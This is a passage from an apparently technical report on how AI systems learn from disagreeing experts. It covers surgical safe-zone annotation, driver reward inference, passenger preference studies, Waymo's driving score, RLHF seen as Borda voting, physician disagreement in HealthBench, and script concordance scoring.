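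Planners benefit from being told the structure of the operation. Li and colleagues tested video models on planning how to complete the current phase. Qwen 2.5-VL, with 32 billion parameters, produced valid plans 20.9% of the time when it had to work out the current step from video. This rose to 48.6% when the researchers supplied the step, and to 73.0% when they also listed which steps belong to which phase. Written descriptions of the steps, without that list, gave 44.8%.

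### Merging several surgeons' safe zones

Expert surgeons sometimes disagree about where to cut. In gallbladder removal, the worst common mistake is injuring the main bile duct, and several programs colour the video to show where dissection is safe. One of the best known, GoNoGoNet, was trained on frames from 290 operations. According to Fernicola and colleagues, three surgeons marked a safe "Go" zone and a dangerous "No-Go" zone on each frame, and a fourth reviewed the markings.

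Drawings by different experts never match exactly, so merging them requires a rule. The union keeps every point that at least one surgeon marked, the intersection keeps only points that all of them marked, and a majority rule keeps points that more than half marked. Suppose the bile duct lies 10 mm from the edge of the gallbladder. Three surgeons mark the tissue as safe up to 4, 6 and 9 mm from that edge, and as dangerous from 5, 7 and 9.5 mm onwards.

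| Rule | Go zone | Distance from Go zone to duct | No-Go zone begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0 to 9 mm | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| Majority | 0 to 6 mm | 4 mm | 7 mm |
| Intersection | 0 to 4 mm | 6 mm | 9.5 mm |

Under the union, the least cautious surgeon sets the Go zone and the most cautious one sets the No-Go zone. Using the union for both zones colours the tissue between 5 and 9 mm as both safe and dangerous, while using the intersection for both leaves everything from 4 to 9.5 mm uncoloured. The cautious combination is the intersection for Go and the union for No-Go, which here makes 0 to 4 mm Go and 5 mm onwards No-Go.

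The downside of caution grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each surgeon independently marks a safe spot as safe 90% of the time and a dangerous spot as safe 5% of the time.

| Rule for the Go zone | Safe spot included, 3 surgeons | Dangerous spot included, 3 surgeons | Safe spot included, 6 surgeons | Dangerous spot included, 6 surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 99.9% | 14% | Nearly 100% | 26% |
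| Majority | 97% | 0.7% | 98% | 0.01% |
| Intersection | 73% | 0.01% | 53% | Almost 0% |

The figures that make majority voting look like the best compromise assume that surgeons make mistakes independently, which may not be true around the bile duct. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 97% of 252 bile duct injuries mainly to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistakes one duct for another. If the same illusion fools most of the panel, the majority will mark the wrong tissue as safe, and a lone dissenter may be right.

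The figures also treat every difference as a mistake. If two of the surgeons approach the gallbladder from the front and the third from behind, a majority rule deletes the third surgeon's zone, while the intersection keeps only tissue that both approaches use, which may be almost nothing. A majority rule can also produce a zone that nobody drew. If one surgeon marks patches 1 and 2, another marks 2 and 3, and the third marks 1 and 3, each patch gets two votes and the merged zone contains all three. Where the approaches really differ, a separate map for each would avoid these problems, provided the program can identify which approach the surgeon is using.

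The rule matters more when the drawings overlap less. A common measure of overlap divides the area both people marked (the intersection) by the area either marked (the union). In one study that Cosma and colleagues review, annotators outlining the gallbladder's duct and artery scored 70%. Choosing the intersection over the union would therefore shrink the marked area in the training data by 30%.

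A test outside the original data suggests that safe tissue is harder to identify than dangerous tissue. Fernicola and colleagues report that six surgeons annotated 47 frames for the test. Against their annotations, GoNoGoNet had an F1 score of 0.58 for Go (safe) zones, down from 0.70 in the original tests, and 0.80 for No-Go (dangerous) zones, down from 0.83. It found only 52% of the Go zone. Its overall accuracy was still 92% because most of each image belongs to neither zone and is easy to label. Missing nearly half of the safe tissue errs on the side of caution, but a surgeon who repeatedly sees the program do this may start to ignore it.

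There is some evidence that coloured zones change what surgeons do. In a small randomised experiment with videos, an alert zone raised the share of safe incisions from 58% to 90%. In another experiment, anatomical overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer. The remaining changes, about 8% of all answers, were not judged safer. Cosma and colleagues found no study in which such a system reduced bile duct injuries.

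GoNoGoNet analysed 11 operations that ended in bile duct injury and 11 that did not. Surgeons worked outside the Go zone more often in the operations with injuries, but the movements that caused the injuries occurred in the Go zone, the No-Go zone and unmarked tissue. To find out why the program coloured a spot green, an investigator would need each surgeon's original drawing, the merging rule and any changes the reviewer made. These records could also matter in a malpractice case if a lawyer presented the coloured zone as the accepted standard, because a merged map does not show whether the experts agreed.

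## Recorded drivers and studies of what passengers want

Most car passengers can also drive, so researchers can compare how a person drives with how she likes to be driven, which they can't do with surgical patients. The comparison matters for conditioning, which can reproduce one person's style, because a driving style is only worth reproducing if somebody wants to be driven that way.

### Ten drivers on a simulated motorway

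In *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues recorded ten people driving on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each person supplied 50 recordings of 40 seconds, for about 5.5 hours across all ten. The drivers decided only when to change lane. An automatic controller set the speed and kept a safe distance from the car in front.

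The reward has three features, all penalties. The free-right penalty applies for every tenth of a second in which the driver could move into the lane on her right. Each lane change adds a single 30-point penalty. The distance penalty grows as the car in front gets closer and disappears when the road ahead is clear. Likmeta and colleagues also use the distance penalty, rather than a separate speed feature, to represent the wish to go fast, because the controller slows the car when it comes up behind a slower one.

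Their program never has to simulate traffic to find the weights. It trains a small network to copy a driver, then works out how each penalty would change if the network's settings $\theta$ changed slightly. If the driver is already doing the best she can under her own reward, no small change can help, so the weighted changes must cancel out:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_i(\theta)=0,$$

where $\mu_i(\theta)$ is the expected total of feature $i$. Suppose that moving right slightly sooner would save a driver three points of free-right penalty and cost her one point of distance penalty. If she has no reason to move either sooner or later, one point of distance must matter to her as much as three points of free-right. With weights that add up to 1, she gets 0.75 for distance and 0.25 for keeping right.

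The program knew who had made each recording and sorted the drivers into four groups by expectation-maximisation.

| Group | Drivers | Weight on keeping right | Weight on avoiding lane changes | Weight on distance (and so speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Drivers in group 1 kept right and overtook when the controller began to slow them down. Those in group 2 rarely used the right-hand lane and concentrated on keeping up their speed. The other two drivers never moved left in any recording. One moved right as soon as she could, while the other, in group 4, waited. Her weights roughly explain the wait. A lane change takes about 24 points ($0.81\times30$) off her score, and staying out of a free right-hand lane takes off 1.9 points a second, so moving over raises her score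 only if the lane would stay free for more than about 13 seconds.

The ten drivers' average weights are 0.39 for keeping right, 0.08 for avoiding lane changes and 0.53 for distance, and none of the four groups has similar weights.

Grouping the drivers by reward also gave different results from grouping them by behaviour. When Likmeta and colleagues grouped them by behaviour, using their feature totals, two drivers from group 2 joined the three from group 1, and the two who never moved left were placed together. A network trained to copy one driver sometimes predicted other members of her group poorly, even though the program had given them all the same reward. Drivers with the same aims can behave differently, as two surgeons can.

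The weights are less informative about safety. The controller set the following distance, so the recordings cannot show whether these drivers disagree about how much room to leave. The distance feature also combines two motives. A driver who changes lane to keep up her speed and one who changes lane to stay far from other cars would both get a high weight on it.

Some of the weights may reflect the choice of features more than the driver. Likmeta and colleagues warn that a poor set of features usually puts all the weight on one feature, and group 3 has that pattern. They also trained a simulated car on each group's reward and compared its score with the human drivers' scores. The trained car generally did best, as it should, but for group 2, which contains half the drivers, the training failed and the car did worst.

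### An expert whose preferences changed

Conditioning on a person's identity assumes that the person has one style. Likmeta and colleagues tested this on records from 1946 to 2010 of the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy. The operator has to keep the lake low enough to avoid floods but full enough to supply farms downstream. Their program divided the records into five periods and fitted separate weights to each.

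From 1960 to 1988, supplying water had a weight of 0.47 and preventing floods 0.33. After a record flood in 1987, preventing floods had a weight of 0.94 from 1989 to 2002. In the last period, which began in 2003 and included three summers of extreme drought, avoiding drought had a weight of 0.59 and supplying water 0.41, leaving almost no weight for preventing floods.

A model fitted to the whole period gave weights of 0.47 to floods, 0.34 to supply and 0.19 to drought. These weights describe neither the years after the flood nor the years of drought. Some of the changes may reflect a new decision-maker rather than a change of mind, since one person is unlikely to have made the decisions for 65 years. Likmeta and colleagues also needed to know the lake's history to decide that five periods was a sensible number. Still, an engineer who labels data only by demonstrator could make the same mistake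 by fitting one model to all the data from a surgeon who changed her technique after a bad outcome.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Early work on driving styles assumed that passengers want a self-driving car to drive as they do. In 2015 Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard recorded real drivers with different styles and fitted a reward to their driving by maximum-entropy IRL. They argued that passengers would be comfortable in a self-driving car only if its style was similar to their own, according to Ilievski's lecture slides, *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles for Demonstration*. *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles* had the same aim for sudden swerves, and its method could approximate a good variety of the manoeuvres that different people demonstrated.

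*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested with 15 students whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route that included merging, changing lanes and turning at junctions. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of these situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

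The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs. To hide this, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and the order of events. They also smoothed out the wobbles caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by such quirks. They measured how defensive each style was by averaging features such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns.

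On average the students preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p=0.012$). In each situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Their view of how defensively they drove had a correlation of 0.86 with how defensive a car they preferred, but only 0.40 with how they had actually driven.

The results varied a good deal between students and situations. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four situations, while the other six rated their own style highest, or joint highest, in all four. The difference between the students' own style and the one they preferred was statistically significant in only two situations. In one of the other two, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car and then merging back, the students had driven more defensively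 on average than the style they preferred. One student complained that the car left more room than she would have, although the driving was her own.

The evidence is also weaker than the $p$-value suggests, because the test appears to treat about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent. Most of the students were under 25. The simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals, so the students couldn't feel the car brake or turn, and that may have affected which style they found comfortable. The study offered only four styles, so it could not measure how defensive a car each student wanted.

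The University of Michigan's later *What humans want in an automated vehicle* examines whether riders feel safer in a car with a personality like theirs. It reports that riders felt least safe when they scored highly on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. The researchers recommended making the car agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. That fits with Basu and colleagues' finding that people tend to want a careful car, though feeling safe in a car is different from preferring its style.

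These results matter for conditioning. Suppose a woman follows other cars at 1.33 seconds when she drives but prefers 2 seconds when she is a passenger. A perfect copy of her driving would follow too closely for her, and more recordings would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.33 seconds. Basu and colleagues conclude that cars will need other kinds of input from their users. The program could ask her to compare rides, but it would need comparisons from several situations because her preferences may change between them.

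### Scoring more than one good path

Collecting judgements instead of demonstrations raises the question of how to score a car when several paths are acceptable. Developers have often measured the average distance between the path a program predicts and the one path the recorded driver took. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Its dataset is for programs that turn camera images directly into a path, and contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control.

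For each scene, raters find the moment when the car has to decide what to do. A separate program generates up to 64 paths, and filtering reduces them to a dozen or fewer. The raters choose three different paths, at least one of them good, and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

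A program's path then earns points for being close to any of the three. Xu and colleagues check its position after 3 and 5 seconds. At normal speeds, a path can be up to 1 m off to the side and 4 m ahead or behind after 3 seconds, and up to 1.8 m and 7.2 m after 5 seconds, without losing anything. (The limits are tighter at low speeds.) Beyond that the score falls steeply:

$$\text{score}=s\times0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},$$

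where $s$ is the raters' score for the reference path and $d$ is the error divided by the permitted error, using whichever direction is worse. The program takes the best score among the three reference paths at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

In the obstacle example, suppose the raters give 9 to a path 3 m to the left, 9 to a path 3 m to the right, and 6 to a path that stops well short of the obstacle. The recorded driver went left.

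| Predicted path | Distance from the recorded path | Waymo's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m to the left | 0 m | 9 |
| Straight into the obstacle | 3 m | 4 |
| 3 m to the right | 6 m | 9 |

Measured by distance alone, hitting the obstacle scores better than passing it safely on the right. Waymo's score gives full credit for passing on either side and the minimum for taking the path between them. Xu and colleagues show a real case in which a program drove fast between staying in lane and changing lane, and scored 4. Across 19 programs that other teams submitted, the two measures agreed only roughly, and one of the best programs by distance was among the worst by Waymo's score.

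The score can also miss a collision. A path that is on the left after 3 seconds and on the right after 5 would match a good path both times and score 9, even if it hit the obstacle in between. A good path that resembles none of the three reference paths gets the same 4 as a collision, so a sound but unusual technique scores well only if the raters included it. The raters also had to choose three different paths even when some of them weren't good. Many of the second and third paths scored below 6, the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so those scenes may have only one good reference path to match.

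The deductions also reflect a judgement about style. A driver who brakes earlier than the raters think necessary loses a point, although some of Basu and colleagues' students might have preferred her driving. A path loses 2 points for breaking a traffic law, so one whose only fault is a single violation scores 8, the same as a lawful path with needless braking and slow progress. Good driving elsewhere can therefore offset a violation, which means the score penalises breaking the law but doesn't make obeying it a constraint. That has some justification in emergencies, where a car may have to leave the road to avoid a crash, but it is harder to defend as a general rule.

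Developers already train on these ratings. The program Poutine used Waymo's score as the reward in a final stage of reinforcement learning. It scored 7.99, the highest of the programs that Xu and colleagues describe. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.56. The final stage helped the two programs by different amounts, which Xu and colleagues attribute mostly to the choice of reward. However, the programs also learned from different datasets and used different written reasoning, and a program trained on a score has an advantage when judged by it. HMVLM scored 7.74 without a final stage of reinforcement learning.

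Each reference path has only one score in the formula, so a program trained this way cannot learn whether another rater would have ranked left and right differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a German dataset that also accepts several manoeuvres per scene and includes experts' reasoning. This reasoning could help show whether two people who chose different paths had different aims or saw the hazard differently.

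### Bad habits and driving styles

Some differences between drivers are not legitimate disagreements. AutoSpies' *AI Is Learning Bad Habits From Human Drivers* (2026), a September summary of an article on the motoring site CarBuzz, describes drivers who keep going when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, and whose decision may depend on who the pedestrian is. The research behind the article is probably Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, which appeared the same month.

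Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. To look for similar biases in AI, they had a model describe real street images, checked and edited the results, and kept 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross. They varied only the pedestrian's personal details and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender the text did not mention but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. The other three models nearly always stopped, though Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians, compared with at least 99.6% of people with other disabilities.

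These results show bias, but not that the models learned it from drivers. Yoldas and colleagues tested general-purpose models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions, not models trained on recordings of people driving. The biases also differed between models. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and less often when the text did not mention gender. Qwen-3 showed the opposite pattern.

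A car can drive badly at crossings without copying human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) studies a program that learned by driving among copies of itself, with no reward for how it treated pedestrians. It gave way in 85% of tests with a moving pedestrian but only 39% with a waiting one. Speeding doesn't have to come from copying people either. Landymore (2026) reports on a Belgian test of Tesla's driver-assistance software in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. The car often drove too fast in 30 km/h zones, but it also displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them.

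Poor copying is another possible cause. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared eight models of motorway driving and found that those learned from data crashed and left the road far more often than those built from rules. Recorded drivers rarely do either, so the models had not learned these faults from the drivers.

When the recorded drivers actually break the law, none of the three ways of combining them removes the problem. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers fail to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing where the law requires it. In a pooled maximum-entropy fit, the reward for not stopping is 0.85 points higher than the reward for stopping ($\ln(70/30)$). Clustering produces a group that doesn't stop, and conditioning gives each driver who doesn't stop a car that doesn't stop either. Programs that infer limits from demonstrations do no better, because they treat whatever the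 experts did as permitted.

Someone therefore has to use a standard from outside the recordings to separate style from law-breaking. Likmeta and colleagues suggest using the groups to find drivers with unwanted habits and removing their demonstrations before training a car. On their simulated motorway, group 2, the largest of the four, would break a rule that drivers must keep right unless overtaking. Stopping less often for Black pedestrians also fails the test for legitimate disagreement, however many drivers do it, because a driver can't give reasons for it as they can for following at 2 seconds instead of 1.5.

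Local customs are harder to classify. In Pittsburgh, when the light turns green, drivers often let one oncoming car turn left in front of them, although the turning car is supposed to wait. A self-driving car that never makes this turn obeys the law, but other drivers will still make it. Its developers therefore need the recordings to predict what people do, even where they don't want the car to copy it.

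## Professionals who disagree about language-model answers

Unlike surgeons and drivers, professionals who judge a language model's answers can all judge exactly the same case. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

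### Fitting a reward to comparisons

For each comparison in which a rater preferred answer $A$ to answer $B$, training adjusts the two answers' rewards, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, to reduce the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$ is a shorter way to write the usual model's probability that a rater picks $A$. Each comparison pushes $r(A)$ up and $r(B)$ down, and the push is stronger when the model expected the opposite choice. With many raters, the pushes balance when the predicted share of choices matches the real share.

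Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to treat uncomplicated appendicitis. One answer recommends removing the appendix and another recommends trying antibiotics first. If 60% of physicians prefer the surgery answer, its learned reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher than that of the antibiotics answer.

Two very different panels can produce that 60%. In one, 60 of 100 physicians always choose surgery and 40 always choose antibiotics. In the other, all 100 lean slightly towards surgery and choose it 60% of the time. The second panel would hardly mind if the chatbot recommended antibiotics, but many physicians in the first would always reject either recommendation. Pooling demonstrations hides such divisions in the same way. Asking everyone the same question twice would reveal them, because all the physicians in the first panel would repeat their answer, compared with 52% in the second ($0.6^2+0.4^2$).

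### Pooled comparisons as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model fitted to all raters' pooled choices ranks three or more answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward.

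Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and count an answer as beating itself half the time. At the best fit, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+c\,r(a),$$

where $c$ comes from a small penalty on large rewards. The right-hand side increases with $r(a)$ and is otherwise the same for every answer. An answer that wins more comparisons must therefore have a higher reward.

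A third answer in the appendicitis example might also recommend antibiotics but explain them vaguely. All 100 physicians would prefer the clear antibiotics answer to the vague one. The 60 who favour surgery would rank the surgery answer above both, and the other 40 would rank it below both.

| Answer | Against surgery | Against clear antibiotics | Against vague antibiotics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
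| Surgery | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Antibiotics, clearly explained | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Antibiotics, vaguely explained | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clear antibiotics answer now has the highest reward, although no physician has changed her mind and surgery still beats each alternative 60 to 40. Whoever picks the answers for comparison can therefore influence which treatment wins. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the surgery camp pretended to prefer the vague antibiotics answer to the clear one, surgery would win again, with an average of 60% against 40% for the clear answer and 50% for the vague one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport.

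*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) continues the comparison with voting. It observes that RLHF inherits the known faults of the Borda count, including that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have separate candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. These changes could worsen the problem in the table. A chatbot that has begun to favour antibiotics will supply more antibiotics answers for the next round, and comparisons with the weak ones will raise the average of the good ones.

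### Why the winner may not do the most good

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose seeing this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and 20% better off by 20 points each. The average benefit is $0.2\times20-0.8\times1=3.2$ points, but an answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons to one without it, so its learned reward is 1.39 lower.

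Pooling ranks answers by average benefit if each rater's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise may meet these conditions, but disagreement between two camps of physicians violates independence, because a physician who rates surgery unusually high tends to rate antibiotics unusually low.

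Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. A student who badly needs the grant and one who is mildly curious about it both pick the same answer, and the comparisons don't record how much it matters to each of them. Ignoring strength of feeling has one advantage, since a system that responded to it could let a few people with extreme views decide the result.

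Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $A$ beats $B$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split requires the fraction to be about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10, so the model needs comparisons with other answers to tell a mild preference from a contested one.

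They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
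|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. The gain came from ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself.

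The cautious rule suits harmful requests better than disputed treatments. Suppose half the physicians score surgery 9 and antibiotics 1, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives 4 to a vague answer that recommends neither. Each treatment averages 5, but the rule picks the vague answer. The method also predicts the distribution of scores for each answer separately, so it can show that both treatments are contested, but not that the physicians who like one dislike the other.

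### How often physicians agree

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests language models on medical conversations. Physicians judged whether answers met written criteria, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) states that the benchmark's creators reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, about the same as between physicians and an automated grader.

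Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people saying "met" at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. The physicians' disagreement rate was therefore only a little over a third lower than chance.

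Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 2.4% doesn't rule out rival schools of medicine. In the earlier example of two surgeons rating four bypass operations, one took a point off for open gaps and the other for closed ones. Both gave an average of 3, so a measure of overall strictness would show no difference between them. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried letting each physician apply each criterion differently. This halved the share attributed to the criterion but left the 81.8% unchanged.

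They couldn't tell how much of that remainder was consistent opinion, because no physician judged the same case twice. The remainder could include a lot of noise. They cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

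| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

If a question about a drug dose omits the patient's kidney function, one physician may assume it is normal and another may not. They could then disagree about the answer even if they would treat any actual patient identically. Adding the missing facts should remove some of this disagreement, though the labels explained only about 3% of the variation.

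Surprisingly, genuine ambiguity made no difference. The criteria may partly explain this. Two physicians who prefer different treatments can still agree that an answer should make clear that the evidence is unsettled. Criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement of any group, at 19.2%. HealthBench therefore provides little evidence about how physicians would split if they had to choose a treatment.

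Also, 94.1% of cases had exactly two judges, which is too few to show how divided the profession is. Two judges would disagree half the time if the profession were evenly divided and 18% of the time if it were divided 90 to 10, so a single disagreement is consistent with either.

### Giving credit for a minority answer

Medical schools use script concordance tests, which preserve some of the experts' disagreement. Test-takers read about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learn a new fact. They rate how that fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the suitability of the treatment, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). A panel of experts answers the same questions. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

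*Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives the example of ten experts, of whom six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A candidate who answers +1 gets 6/6, or 1 point. An answer of +2 gets 3/6, or 0.5, and an answer of 0 gets 1/6, or about 0.17.

*Script Concordance Tests*, a set of guidelines from 2008, describes this as the most common scoring method but says that the best method is still debated. The choice of method matters most when a panel is polarised. Suppose five experts choose −2, four choose +2 and one chooses 0. The table applies four of the scoring rules listed in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* to this panel.

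| Scoring rule | Credit for −2 | Credit for 0 | Credit for +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the experts who chose it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only the most popular answer counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the most popular answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from the experts' mean | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Scoring by distance from the experts' mean gives nearly full marks to an answer that only one expert in ten supports, because the mean can fall between the answers most of them prefer.

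Proportional credit treats both camps much better, but it still favours the majority. On the 6–3–1 question, the ten experts would average 0.77, while a program that always predicted the most popular answer would get 1. A program could therefore outscore the average expert without reasoning better than any of them. An expert from a minority school would lose points on every question where the schools differ.

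Language models have not yet benefited from this in published tests. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint, tested four models on 750 such questions, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The published version tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but scored below senior trainees and fully qualified physicians. Models tuned for reasoning chose the extreme answers too often. Models also tried to find meaning in irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians ignore, according to ICT&health's *Study* (2025). These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

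Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, wrote similar questions from real emergency cases but scored responses against a single answer. Two emergency physicians gave the same score 52.6% of the time, and a third settled the rest. Whenever the first two differed, at least one of them was wrong according to the final answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking's agreement with these answers (weighted kappa) rose from 0.676 to 0.796 when it received the physician's written reasons, which contained no new clinical facts. The original gap may therefore have come partly from disagreement about which evidence deserved most weight, though the reasons may also have revealed the answer.

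The usual recommendation is a panel of 15 to 20 experts, which is expensive to recruit. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (Hudon, 2025) replaced the experts with six AI panellists by using three language models, each with and without the students' course notes. Students' answers correlated more closely with the panellists that had the notes (0.64 against 0.41), as one would expect if both had learned from the same material. But disagreements between these panellists reflect differences between models and prompts, and there is no reason to expect them to match the disagreements between schools of physicians.

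### Grouping raters by agreement

Developers can also sort raters into groups, as other researchers have done with demonstrators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measure how often each pair of raters agrees on the items both have labelled, and group raters who tend to agree. They take a majority vote within each group and train a model to predict every group's label. In 40 datasets covering 18 languages, this method predicted labels better than modelling each rater separately or training on a single majority label.

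These raters labelled hate speech, emotions and positive or negative sentiment, and were not experts judging technique. Belay and colleagues scored the final predictions against the overall majority label, so their results don't show whether grouping represents minorities better. The method also needs pairs of raters who labelled many of the same items. If HealthBench's judgements were spread evenly over its 186 physicians, each pair would share only about two cases.

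In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied how majority labels affect a model's confidence. They used posts that three crowdworkers had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, so again the raters weren't experts. One classifier learned from majority labels, and another learned to predict individual raters and averaged the predictions. On posts that had split the raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the first classifier's average confidence when it was wrong was 71%, and the second's was 49.5%.

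The second classifier was less overconfident but no more accurate. It matched the majority label on 54.5% of all the posts that divided the raters, compared with 57.9% for the first. Averaging the individual predictions at the end may have discarded some of what it had learned about minorities. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that RLHF causes similar overconfidence. A medical chatbot with this flaw would recommend surgery just as confidently when 40% of physicians object as when 2% do.

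### Answers without a stable preference behind them

Grouping and averaging both assume that raters' answers express lasting preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers do not. Some raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot, and a different wording or order might have produced the opposite one. Raters can also understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, they seem to disagree when they are judging different things.

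Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding these cases by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. They estimate that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that many preferences are real, especially when one answer is clearly better.

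Removing inconsistent raters is risky when the raters are experts. A surgeon who considers two techniques equally good, but has to choose one, may well choose differently next time. Her inconsistency reflects sound judgement. A filter that removes her and keeps colleagues who each always choose the same technique will make the profession look more divided than it is. Letting raters answer "equally good" would avoid some of this distortion, but it would not help with raters who misunderstand the question in the same way every time, because they pass any test of consistency.

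### What the raters are there to do

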